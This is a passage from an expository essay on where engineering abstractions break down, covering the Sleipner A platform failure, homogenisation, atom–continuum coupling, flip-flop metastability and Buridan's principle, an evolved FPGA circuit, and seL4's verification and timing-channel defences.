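The mesh affected the calculated load on the wall, while the wall's strength depended on its steel reinforcement, which was also inadequate. The part that failed had no stirrups (steel ties that help concrete resist shear), and the bars across the corner of the tricell were too short. Statoil also found that the designers had given the joint the same shear reinforcement as the adjoining walls, without analysing the joint separately.

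Collins and colleagues explain how the two errors combined. The computer model underestimated the shear force, while the design rules overestimated how much the compression in the wall would help it resist shear. The design software therefore did not mark the ends of the tricell walls as critical places for an engineer to check by hand. Their figures, given as the height of water pressing on the wall, show how large the second error was:

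| Height of water | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure according to the analysis made after the accident |
| 65 m | Estimated height at the actual failure |
| 70 m | Height the wall needed to withstand safely |
| 105 m | Required strength, with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure according to the 1977 Norwegian concrete code |

The later analysis put failure at a water height only 3 metres, or about 5 per cent, below the estimated actual height. SINTEF's excerpt calls these figures depths, but they measure down to the break, not to the bottom of the base. The wall broke about 32 metres above the bottom, so the bottom was then about 97 metres below the surface.

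This close match came mainly from a change in the physics, although it is often credited to a more careful finite-element calculation. Collins and Vecchio used a model of how reinforced concrete behaves under load, based on laboratory experiments, whereas the original analysis treated it as perfectly elastic. They made the calculation after the accident, so it was not a blind prediction, although their first run gave 62 metres. They also calculated that extending the stirrups higher or lengthening the bars by about half a metre would have let the wall withstand roughly 20 metres more water. With either change, the base would probably have survived that day, but without the required safety margin.

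The design therefore failed on two of the three questions about soundness. The calculation is static, so the levels agree when the solution on the mesh matches the solution of the elastic equations, and here it did not. The bottom-level assumption also failed, because the strength rules did not describe the real concrete. A perfect mesh would have corrected only the forces, and Statoil's investigators concluded that this would not have been enough to make the design correct. The engineers designed the replacement by hand and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

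### When averages are right and the worst point is wrong

Concrete is a mixture of stones, sand and cement, so even the elastic equations describe an average. Homogenisation replaces a fine mixture with a uniform material that behaves the same way on a large scale. Heat flow is a simple example, in which the temperature gradient corresponds to the strain in a loaded wall.

Take a stack of thin layers of equal thickness, with conductivities of 1 and 100 in turn. Conductivity is the heat flow divided by the temperature gradient. Heat crossing the stack has to pass through every layer, so in a steady state the flow q is the same in all of them. The gradient is q in the weakly conducting layers and q/100 in the others, and the mean gradient is

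(q + 0.01q)/2 = 0.505q.

The conductivity of the whole stack is therefore q/(0.505q), or about 1.98. The ordinary average, 50.5, is correct only for heat flowing along the layers, where every layer has the same gradient. *Deep learning and multi-level featurization of graph representations of microstructural data* (2022) describes uniform flow and uniform gradient as typical simplifying assumptions in homogenisation. Other arrangements of the same two materials in equal amounts give values between 1.98 and 50.5, so the proportions alone do not determine the large-scale conductivity.

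Suppose the mean gradient is 1 degree per millimetre and the weakly conducting material cracks above 1.5. In the uniform model, the gradient is 1 everywhere, so one could prove that nothing cracks. In the real stack, the gradient is 1.98 in every weakly conducting layer, so all of those layers crack. The uniform model gives exactly the right heat flow until they do.

With layers 1 millimetre thick, the temperatures in the two models differ by up to 0.98 degrees. Making the layers a hundred times thinner reduces this to less than 0.01 degrees, but the gradient in the weakly conducting layers is still 1.98. Scale separation therefore makes the uniform model accurate for temperatures and total heat flow, but not for the largest gradient.

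The same thing happens with stress. A small round hole in a large stretched plate hardly changes the plate's overall stiffness, but it triples the stress at the hole's edge, however small the hole. *Homogenization and field concentrations in heterogeneous media* points out that effective properties have an upper limit no matter how the materials are arranged, but some arrangements can greatly amplify local fields.

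Stiffness depends on the whole body, so one bad spot changes it little. But a brittle material starts to crack wherever the local stress first exceeds its strength. The crack then concentrates stress at its tip and can spread through material that was safe before. Ductile metals tolerate local overloads better, because the overloaded spot can stretch and pass some of its load to its surroundings.

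A homogenised model can also miss how a whole structure fails. *Physical Meaning and Experimental Check of a Variational Principle for Macro-to-Micro Transition* compares a layered structure with one made of an equivalent uniform material. Under prescribed forces, only the layered structure failed by slipping along planes that crossed much of it. When the boundary movements were prescribed instead, the slip planes spread evenly and both structures failed at the same load, so the uniform substitute was adequate only in this second case.

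One remedy is to keep more information than just the average. *Local Field Statistics in Linear Elastic Unidirectional Fibrous Composites* (2024) calculates how much the stress varies inside fibre composites to predict local failure. In the layered stack, the gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.98, a clear sign that local values can differ greatly from the mean. But a standard deviation does not generally limit the maximum, because a very small region can have an enormous stress without affecting the standard deviation much. Another remedy, which *Representative Volume Element* (2025) describes, is to simulate a small sample of the mixture in detail. The large-scale model supplies the strain, the sample deforms or cracks, and its average stress goes back into the large-scale model.

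### Joining atoms to a continuum

Near a crack tip, even a detailed continuum model may be too coarse, because a crack advances by breaking bonds between atoms. Simulating every atom in a component is impossible, so the quasicontinuum method simulates individual atoms only where the deformation changes sharply and uses a continuum elsewhere. Early versions produced false forces, known as ghost forces, at the boundary between the two.

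A row of evenly spaced atoms shows how they arise. Suppose each atom interacts with the atoms one and two places away, and the row is uniformly stretched. Let p be the pull between atoms two places apart. Atom −3 pulls atom −1 to the left with force p, and atom 1 pulls it to the right with the same force, so the two pulls cancel.

The model now treats atoms 0 and below individually and the rest as a continuum. The early method adds up the energy atom by atom, assigning half of each bond's energy to the atom at either end. In the continuum, it replaces each long bond with an estimate based on the distance between immediate neighbours. The bond between atoms −1 and 1 therefore keeps only atom −1's half of its energy. A force of p pulls atom −1 to the left but only p/2 pulls it to the right, which leaves a ghost force of p/2 to the left. The same calculation gives p/2 to the right on atoms 0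 and 1, and p/2 to the left on atom 2.

Each description is exact for a uniformly stretched row when used alone, and the error comes entirely from joining them. The four ghost forces add up to zero, so checking the total force would not reveal them. The patch test reveals them by stretching the material uniformly and checking that the force on every atom is zero, as *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error* (2008) explains. A method that passes this test can still be inaccurate where the stretching is uneven, such as near a crack.

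Researchers have proposed several corrections. *Consistent Energy-Based Atomistic/Continuum Coupling for Two-Body Potentials in One and Two Dimensions* (2010) describes methods that change the energy formula near the boundary so that a uniformly stretched material is in balance. One of these, the quasi-nonlocal method, removes ghost forces for short-range interactions but not for longer-range ones, according to *Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009). Another approach calculates the force on each atom directly, using the atomic model on one side of the boundary and the continuum model on the other. This passes the patch test for a boundary of any shape, but the forces no longer come from a single energy, so it is harder to prove that the calculated state is stable. Blended methods change gradually from one model to the other across a wider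 region.

### The tyranny of scales

The philosopher Batterman (2011), in *The Tyranny of Scales*, used the difficulty of linking such models to challenge the idea that scientists can simply work upwards from atoms. Different behaviour dominates at different scales, and the behaviour of a large piece of material reflects many effects that are almost invisible at the atomic scale. Engineers therefore usually start from continuum equations and measure the constants in them. A uniform elastic solid needs only two such constants, whatever atoms it contains. Batterman proposed using structures of intermediate size to connect the two approaches. According to *Review of Robert W. Batterman's A Middle Way*, he later argued that these structures also give the best explanation of why the continuum laws hold.

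Steel is a favourite example in this debate because someone who extrapolated from a perfect crystal of iron atoms would expect it to be far more brittle than it is. Steel contains dislocations, which are irregularities in the crystal that can move and absorb the energy of a blow. It also contains regions of a hard compound called cementite, tens of micrometres across, which block the dislocations. Effective field theory relies on a wide gap between the energies it covers and those it leaves out. But steel has important structure at many sizes between an atom and a rail, so a single average across them is unreliable.

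Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, agrees that scientists need models at several scales, but denies that this makes the behaviour of steel impossible to explain from smaller-scale facts. In his view, a reductionist only has to explain, from those facts, why each larger-scale model can ignore most of the detail beneath it, and does not have to derive everything from atoms in one step.

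He supports this with a formula for the stress needed to move a dislocation:

σ = (2μ/(1 − ν)) exp(−2πd/(b(1 − ν))).

Here μ and ν are elastic constants, d is the distance between the layers of atoms that slide past each other, and b is the length of one slip. The formula omits most facts about individual atoms, but it depends strongly on the ratio d/b. With ν = 0.3, reducing d/b from 1 to 0.5 makes the required stress about 90 times greater. This helps explain why metals, which have a high ratio, bend, while ceramics, which have a low one, tend to break.

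Franklin's reply refutes the claim that atomic theory cannot explain dislocations, but Batterman's practical point still holds. Nobody would have found this formula by averaging over a perfect crystal, and Franklin accepts that some constants in such calculations may come from measurement or from models at other scales. An engineer who relies on the result therefore depends on those measurements as well as the atomic theory.

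## Digital circuits and inputs that arrive at the wrong moment

Chip designers can choose transistors and wiring that make a simple description accurate, whereas the designers of Sleipner A had little control over how concrete behaves. The chip designers' description treats every voltage as a 0 or a 1, and modern chips match it billions of times per second for years. It can fail when a signal from outside changes just as the chip reads it, and no design can completely rule out this failure.

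### How a voltage becomes a bit

A voltage can take any value in a continuous range, so chip makers need rules for which voltages count as which bit. In the 5-volt TTL chips common in the 1970s, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1. Outputs have stricter limits, below 0.4 volts for 0 and above 2.4 volts for 1. A signal can therefore pick up 0.4 volts of interference on its way to the next chip and still be read correctly. That chip then sends out a voltage within the output limits, so small errors don't build up from one chip to the next.

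Voltages between 0.8 and 2 volts have no digital meaning, so the abstraction map is undefined there. Designers must ensure that no circuit reads a voltage while it is changing from one valid range to the other. Most chips use a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate. Flip-flops, which store one bit each, sample their inputs only at a tick, and designers leave enough time between ticks for every voltage inside the chip to settle.

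But a key press, or a signal from a circuit with a different clock, can arrive at any moment. If it changes just as a flip-flop samples it, the flip-flop can get stuck between 0 and 1, a condition that engineers call metastability. A flip-flop holds its bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which turns a high voltage into a low one and a low one into a high one. The loop has two stable states and a balance point between them. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares this point to the top of a hump on a miniature-golf course, where a ball can rest until the slightest disturbance sends it down one side. Near the balance point, the difference V between the loop's two voltages grows exponentially,

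V(t) = V₀ exp(t/τ),

where V₀ is the difference at the moment of sampling and τ is a constant of the circuit. The closer V₀ is to zero, the longer the flip-flop takes to settle.

Tom Chaney, an engineer in St Louis, built a device to demonstrate the effect. According to Portland State University's Asynchronous Research Center (2023), the device splits each pulse in two. One half sets a flip-flop and the other resets it. A section of cable that slides like a trombone adjusts which half arrives first. When the two arrive at nearly the same time, the flip-flop's output drops to a middle voltage and stays there for a variable time before settling high or low.

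A metastable voltage is dangerous because different parts of a chip may read it differently. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply blew up in the laboratory after the craft had passed a year of tests. Two circuits had sampled the same external signal and settled on different values, so the logic entered an inconsistent state and switched on too many units at once.

### Why no circuit can always decide in time

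The computer scientist Leslie Lamport traced the problem to a much older puzzle about a donkey midway between two bales of hay, which starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (2012), in *Buridan's Principle*, a paper he first wrote in 1984, turned the puzzle into a short argument:

1. Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let the donkey start at x, somewhere between them. Let Aₜ(x) be its position after time t.
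2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.
3. Assume that Aₜ(x) is a continuous function of x, so that it never jumps when x changes slightly.
4. A continuous function cannot get from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between. For every t, therefore, some starting points leave the donkey between the bales at time t. By continuity, these points fill an interval of nonzero width.

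Since t can be as long as we like, some starting points leave the donkey undecided until it starves. Lamport's general conclusion, called Buridan's principle, is that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision about a continuous input within a bounded time. In a flip-flop, the input is the arrival time of the signal. If one arrival time leads to a stored 0 and another to a stored 1, for any deadline there is an arrival time between them that leaves the flip-flop undecided past that deadline.

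Lamport's next example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either wait or cross. Let the train reach the crossing at time 0, and let x be the time when the car reaches the stop sign. At time 0, the car is on the far side of the track if x is early enough, and still on the near side if x is later than 0. By continuity, some value of x puts the car on the track as the train arrives, and because the track has width, so does a range of values. A driver who arrives within that range starts to cross, hesitates and perhaps switches several times between brake and accelerator.

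Two aircraft on a collision course need a separate argument, because the pilots can pass each other at any angle and so do not face a discrete choice. Lamport treats one aircraft as a stationary balloon and has the other fly north towards it. He assumes that the moving aircraft cannot stop, so it always crosses the vertical plane through the balloon. He also assumes that if the aircraft starts far enough to the east, it passes the balloon to the east, and likewise for west, above and below.

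If a rectangle of starting positions is large enough, every aircraft starting on its edge passes the balloon on the corresponding side. The points where these aircraft cross the balloon's plane form a closed loop around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a single point, the loop also shrinks continuously to a point, and it must touch the balloon on the way. Some starting position therefore leads to a collision, whatever continuous rule the pilot follows. Any proof that aircraft avoid collisions must drop one of these assumptions, for example by letting the pilot switch manoeuvres instantaneously.

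### Three attempts to escape

Lamport argues that a default rule such as "if in doubt, wait", which most people suggest when they hear the argument, doesn't solve the problem. The driver still has to decide whether he is in doubt, which is another discrete decision about a continuous input. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin. The candidates could still go to court over whether the count was close enough. A default only moves the balance point, which the Asynchronous Research Center (2022) compares to a continental divide that a person with a shovel can shift but not remove. Always waiting would work because it eliminates the decision, but no driver will wait for a train that is an hour away.

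Random noise makes long indecision unpredictable but not impossible. Some argue that noise would end the indecision, since vibrations soon knock a balanced ball off a knife edge. Lamport agrees that noise prevents anyone from starving the donkey on purpose. But if the ball starts in a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall.

Quantum mechanics is harder to dismiss, because some measurements have only discrete results. Lamport considered a device that reads a changing signal with a single electron. The signal controls a magnet that sets the electron's spin, and a second magnet deflects the electron up or down into one of two detectors. The spin has only two values, so the device seems to give a result on time. But a time limit requires the electron to start within a limited region, and by the uncertainty principle it then has some chance of moving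 so fast that it passes between the detectors. This is the weakest of Lamport's three replies, because it covers only one device and he admitted that he had no general proof for quantum systems.

The argument assumes continuity. This assumption can apply to a flip-flop because the device takes time to reach its stable states, and its voltages vary continuously on the way. Lamport recalls in his note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 1976) that engineers used to object that it could not apply, since the stable states are discrete. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* uses differential equations to prove the impossibility for any deterministic device whose components have finite gain and do not change their behaviour over time. No experiment can prove that nature is exactly continuous. Lamport says that, in practice, the principle means a decision may occasionally take far longer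 than usual.

The time limit is essential too. An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Synchronization and metastability* (2009) asks for a circuit that shows which of two game-show contestants pressed a button first. Engineers can build one that never gives an invalid answer, provided it has no deadline.

### Choosing how often to fail

In most computers, a flip-flop's output must settle before the next clock tick, so engineers make late settling extremely unlikely. The usual circuit, called a synchroniser, is a row of two or more flip-flops. The first samples the outside signal and may become metastable. One tick later, the second reads the first's output, which has almost certainly settled by then.

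Ginosar derives the failure rate in two steps. An input change can cause metastability only if it falls within a short window around a clock tick. If changes come at random moments, the number that do so each second is the window's width times the clock frequency times the number of changes per second. The flip-flop then remains undecided after a time t with probability exp(−t/τ), because only starting differences V₀ within that small fraction of the range take so long to grow. Multiplying the two and inverting gives the mean time between failures:

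MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T0·fc·fd).

- t is the time allowed for the flip-flop to settle.
- τ is the constant that governs how fast it leaves the balance point.
- T0 is the width of the window.
- fc is the clock frequency.
- fd is the number of input changes per second.

Take τ = T0 = 20 picoseconds, a clock of 1 GHz and 100 million input changes per second. Then T0·fc·fd = (2 × 10⁻¹¹)(10⁹)(10⁸) = 2 × 10⁶, so the first flip-flop becomes metastable two million times per second. The waiting time determines how often this causes a failure:

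| Waiting time t | t/τ | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 nanoseconds | 20 | 243 seconds, or about four minutes |
| 0.6 nanoseconds | 30 | about two months |
| 0.8 nanoseconds | 40 | about 3,700 years |
| 1.4 nanoseconds | 70 | about 10²⁴ seconds, or 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

An engineer can extend the wait from 0.4 to 1.4 nanoseconds, an increase of one clock period, by adding one more flip-flop. The extra nanosecond reduces failures from one every four minutes to one in about three million times the age of the universe. The question about dynamics therefore has a statistical answer. The digital description is sound only up to a probability, which engineers choose when they decide how long to wait.

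Designers can choose the wait well only if they know τ. If τ is really 40 picoseconds, the same wait of 1.4 nanoseconds gives a failure about every 25 years. Ginosar warns that manufacturing variations can make τ several times larger than simulations predict, and that low voltage or extreme temperatures can increase it by orders of magnitude. The number of synchronisers matters less, because the failure rate rises only in proportion to it.

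The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random moments. Kinniment (2009) notes that inputs can be "malicious" and cause metastability every time. According to Lamport, a test circuit that searches for the balance point can make a device take milliseconds to decide when it normally takes less than a microsecond. A guarantee for typical inputs fails when someone can choose the inputs, as with the all-black ring under rule 128.

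Some circuits are designed to compute with uncertain bits. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (Bund, Lenzen and Medina, 2026) uses a logic with a third value, M, for a bit that may be read as either 0 or 1. "0 and M" is 0, because the unknown bit makes no difference, while "1 and M" is M. The logic over-approximates the possible outputs, so its conclusions hold however the voltage settles, but they can be uninformative. Suppose an adder receives 37 and a number that is either 26 or 27. The sum is 63 or 64, which in binary are 00111111 and 01000000. These differ in seven of the eight bits, so the output is 0MMMMMMM, which could be anything from 0 to 127. Bund and colleagues designed a code in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit, and an adder for it that limits the result to the two correct possibilities. Such a circuit suits tasks where either neighbour is acceptable,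 such as adjusting a clock.

### Building the device to fit the model

In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), the computer scientist Edward Lee distinguishes two uses of models. Scientists fit the model to the thing, so Boltzmann's equation is a good model to the extent that it predicts what gases do. Engineers use the model as a specification and build the thing to fit it, so a chip is good to the extent that it does what its logic diagram prescribes.

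This lets engineers make the bottom-level assumption very nearly true by adding clocks, widening voltage margins and rejecting faulty parts. The assumption never becomes true by definition, because heat can still disturb a chip and a stray particle can flip a bit.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, built a circuit without these precautions (Thompson 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). He used an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the tones repeat.

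Thompson used an evolutionary search to design the circuit. A program generated 50 random configurations, loaded each one onto the real chip and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It then recombined and mutated the best configurations and repeated the process. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The program scored configurations only on their output, so the cells never had to behave as logic gates.

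Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its result. He suspected that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, neither of which appears in the digital description. Two configurations that should have behaved identically according to their logic diagrams therefore behaved differently on the chip, so the commuting condition failed.

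The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10 °C to which the chip had been exposed during the search, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. He planned to test future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that none could succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single chip. These tests would favour more robust circuits, but would not force their cells to act as logic gates, so a proof about the logic diagram would still not apply to them.

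## The seL4 kernel and leaks through timing

Programmers rely on a processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the values in registers and memory. As long as the chip reads its voltages correctly as 0s and 1s, this description is accurate enough to prove theorems about programs. It leaves out how long each instruction takes. Timing rarely changes what a program computes, but it can leak secret data from one program to another.

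The best-studied example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware and decides which program may use which memory, and when. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs and so stays small. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. seL4 runs in autonomous aircraft and mass-produced electric cars.

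### From security properties down to machine code

In 2009 seL4 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification says. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe six levels that the proofs now connect:

| Level | What it describes | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Who may change or learn what | The goal of the levels below |
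| Access-control model | Broad classes of access between programs | No program gains more authority than the policy allows |
| Abstract specification | What each system call does, with some choices left open | It enforces the security properties if the system is set up correctly |
| Executable specification | The same calls as a detailed design | It does only what the abstract specification allows |
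| C code | The source code that programmers wrote | It does only what the executable specification allows |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor runs | It behaves as the proofs assume the C code does |

The links from the abstract specification to the C code are refinement proofs. Let A(s, a) be the set of observable states that the specification allows after a sequence of steps a from a starting state s, and let C(s, a) be the set that the C code can reach. The code refines the specification if

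C(s, a) ⊆ A(s, a) for every s and a.

Where the specification allows several outcomes, the code may produce any of them. A subset of a subset is a subset, so these proofs can be chained.

The compiler is a large program that probably has bugs, so an automatic tool compares the compiled binary with the C code and proves that the two have the same meaning. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists this property for only one configuration, on a 32-bit Arm processor. The confidentiality proof covers more hardware, including 64-bit RISC-V. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced its extension to 64-bit Arm.

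According to seL4's website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the code that relies on assumptions about the hardware. This is good evidence that the proofs work and that the remaining risk lies mostly in their assumptions.

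Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has proved that the abstract specification, the top level of seL4's verification, matches the English descriptions in the kernel's reference manual. One difficult case is the call a program uses to wait for a signal. It returns only after another program sends the signal, so a proof has to allow for any number of unrelated kernel operations in between.

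### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Size or scope |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The boot code starts the kernel in a correct state | About 1,200 lines |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | The processor and memory, untampered with and within their operating conditions |
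| Cache and address-translation management is correct | Part of the assembly code and the hardware |
| No device corrupts memory through direct memory access | Every device that can write to memory without going through the processor |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow | Needed only for confidentiality, and known to be false |

The proofs also cover only a single processor core. Part of the argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory depends on people having listed all the necessary conditions, and the proof checker cannot confirm that the list is complete.

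The confidentiality theorem is still valid even though the assumption about information channels is false. Its conclusion covers only the channels in the model, which include memory and registers but not timing.

### How a correct program can leak a secret

Even without timing, confidentiality is harder to carry down to the code than correctness. Suppose a specification says that a program may output 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. If we write each run as (secret, output), it allows four runs:

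(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1).

An observer who sees the output cannot deduce the secret, because the specification allows that output with either value of the secret. A program that outputs the secret has only the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification allows both, so the program is a correct refinement, yet it reveals the secret every time. Four deterministic programs refine this specification. Two leak the secret, by outputting either it or its opposite, and the other two always output 0 or always output 1.

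Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of this problem in 2008, when they coined the term "hyperproperty" (Finkbeiner 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) summarises their definitions. A trace is the sequence of states in one run. A trace property is a set P of traces, and a system with traces T satisfies P if T ⊆ P. "The output is 0 or 1" is a trace property, because we can check each run separately. Refinement preserves every trace property, because a program's traces are a subset of its specification's.

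A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T is a member of H. Secrecy is a hyperproperty because whether a run leaks a secret depends on which other runs are possible. Suppose each run is a pair of a one-bit secret and an output. The run (1, 1) reveals nothing about the secret if (0, 1) is also possible, but reveals the secret if it is not. Refinement can remove traces, and a subset of a member of H need not be a member, so a refined system may not satisfy a hyperproperty that the original did.

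It does not destroy all of them. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) states two versions of secrecy:

- Noninterference: any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs.
- Generalised noninterference: for any two runs, some run has the public inputs and outputs of one and the secret inputs of the other.

The specification above satisfies generalised noninterference. It does not satisfy ordinary noninterference, because its runs (0, 0) and (0, 1) have different outputs. The copying program violates the generalised version because its runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require a run (1, 0), which the refinement removed. Refinement preserves ordinary noninterference because that property restricts pairs of runs without requiring any further run to exist, and any two runs of a program are also runs of its specification.

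Generalised noninterference is also weak where probabilities matter. A program that outputs a one-bit secret 99 per cent of the time, and the opposite bit otherwise, satisfies it because both outputs are possible for either value of the secret. An observer can still guess the secret correctly 99 per cent of the time.

In their 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues used a form of noninterference that refinement preserves. It requires that if two states look the same to a program and to everything allowed to send it information, they still look the same to that program after any number of steps. To prove this, the team had to remove from the kernel's specification every nondeterministic choice whose result a user program could see. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, but proving the theorem directly about the C code would have taken far longer.

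The work also exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A capability is a token that grants access to an object, and the kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A program that gave up its capability could therefore find out whether another program still held one. Murray and colleagues avoided this by requiring the system's initial setup to keep a spare copy of the capability, which no program can delete.

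### What the hardware model leaves out

Processors keep recently used data in caches, which respond much faster than main memory. When two programs take turns on a processor, data that the first loads can push the second's out of the cache. The second then has to fetch its data again, which slows it by an amount that depends on what the first did.

Processors also execute speculatively, guessing which way a program will branch and starting the work early. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, but the data it fetched stays in the caches. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this. The attacks cause correct code to handle a secret during speculative work, then recover the secret from differences in timing.

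The hardware model behind the seL4 proofs includes the values in registers and memory but omits caches and branch predictors. For a program that cannot measure time, this abstraction satisfies the commuting condition, because caches change how fast a value arrives but not the value itself. A program that reads a clock, or counts how far it gets before the kernel interrupts it, records differences in speed as register values. Two physical states with the same registers and memory can then lead to different register values, so the condition fails.

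The confidentiality theorem stays true because it is about the model. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says that the seL4 verification "has no concept of time". A user who takes the theorem to mean that secrets cannot leak from the physical computer relies on a false bottom-level assumption. Murray and other seL4 developers wrote, five years before Spectre became public, that shared caches certainly gave seL4 timing channels.

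Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, measured how serious these channels were. In one test, two programs on an x86 processor had separate memory and separate parts of the cache, and shared only the kernel. One could still send the other 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or about 395 bits per second. At that rate, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than a second. This was close to a worst case because the sender was cooperating, as a malicious program that handles someone's secrets would.

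### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argued that an operating system should protect time as it already protects memory. Their design divides hardware between groups of programs, called domains, and resets any hardware it can't divide whenever the processor switches domains.

Large caches can be divided by colouring. A page of memory can occupy only certain places in the cache, which make up its colour, so the kernel gives each domain pages of different colours. For a cache of size S with w places for each item and pages of size P, the number of colours is

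S/(wP).

A 1-megabyte cache with w = 16 and 4-kilobyte pages has 1,024/(16 × 4) = 16 colours, so two domains could have eight each.

The small caches inside each core and the branch predictors are unsuitable for colouring, so the kernel has to reset them. The reset can leak information, because it takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore waits until the longest possible reset would have finished. Resetting the small caches, including the slowdown afterwards, took at most about 27 microseconds on the x86 processor and 45 on the Arm one. Both times are less than half a per cent of a 10-millisecond turn. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel and its own interrupts.

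Ge and colleagues then measured the leakage again, in thousandths of a bit per symbol sent. The last column gives the largest reading that chance alone would plausibly produce if nothing leaked:

| Channel | Without protection | With protection | Largest reading consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, level-1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, level-2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, level-1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
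| Arm, level-2 cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The level-2 cache on x86 still leaked. The prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it, was probably the cause, because switching it off cut the leak from 50.5 to 6.4. The kernel had no instruction for resetting the prefetcher.

Heiser, Murray and Klein, in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, concluded that software alone cannot prevent leaks through timing. The instruction set acts as a contract between hardware and software, but it specifies only results and deliberately leaves timing open so that manufacturers can make chips faster. They proposed a stronger contract that requires hardware to give the kernel working mechanisms for dividing or resetting all state that affects timing.

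The x86 and Arm processors that the group tested did not meet this contract. The x86 instruction set had no way to reset only the small caches, so Ge and colleagues had to fill them with other data, which might have left old data behind because the replacement rules were undocumented. Arm had instructions to reset the caches, but could not completely reset some other state. Neither had a hardware instruction for waiting until a fixed time. Programs on different cores can also signal to each other by how heavily they use the memory bus, and no current processor divides the bus precisely enough to prevent this. The work on time protection therefore assumes that only one domain runs at a time.

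RISC-V is an open instruction set, so a group at ETH Zürich and UNSW Sydney was able to add a missing instruction, fence.t, to an open-source core. It resets everything inside the core and then waits until a set time. Buckley and colleagues report that it closed every known timing channel on that processor, added 0.4 per cent to the circuitry and took no longer than resetting the data cache alone. According to Sison, the newer Cheshire platform also has a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and reset one by one. These results show that a fairly simple core can meet the contract with little extra circuitry or delay. Commercial processors have much more hidden state, and their makers would have to find all of it.

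### Proving that timing reveals nothing

A proof of time protection cannot use exact execution times, because manufacturers do not publish enough detail about their hardware to predict them. Heiser and colleagues therefore treat the time an operation takes as an unknown function of the hardware state available to the running program. If that state contains no secret, the time cannot depend on one, whatever the function is.

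The order of memory accesses is also unknown, since processors rearrange them. Buckley and colleagues therefore use an over-approximation, a set of all the addresses that the kernel might touch while serving a domain. If the kernel reads part of an object, the whole object goes into the set. They then consider every possible sequence of accesses within the set, and assume that the sequence the hardware picks depends only on state visible to the running domain. Making the set too large does no harm as long as it stays within the domain's own share of memory. The approach also suits refinement, because the detailed code's memory accesses only have to stay inside the set.

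They used this method to prove a theorem in Isabelle, the proof checker used for seL4. If a kernel satisfies a version of seL4's confidentiality property, accesses only permitted addresses and switches domains correctly, no secret reaches the hardware state that another domain can observe. The theorem assumes that the hardware satisfies the contract.

Showing that seL4 itself meets the conditions has been slow. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains that the team originally planned for the specification to record each address as the kernel touched it. But many of the existing proofs depend on certain operations changing nothing, and recording an address counts as a change. After the team had repaired some of the broken proofs, more than 685 breakages remained, and more were expected at lower levels. The team switched to a fixed set of addresses for each domain and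 now aims to prove that the kernel never holds a reference outside that set.

In September 2026 that proof was still in progress for the abstract specification, and extending it to the C code was at an early stage. Both concern domains that do not communicate. One-way communication is harder because reading shared memory changes the cache, which can send a signal back to the writer. Copying the data between separate buffers removed this leak in tests but added 19 to 34 per cent overhead per page.

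### Rowhammer and memory that changes by itself

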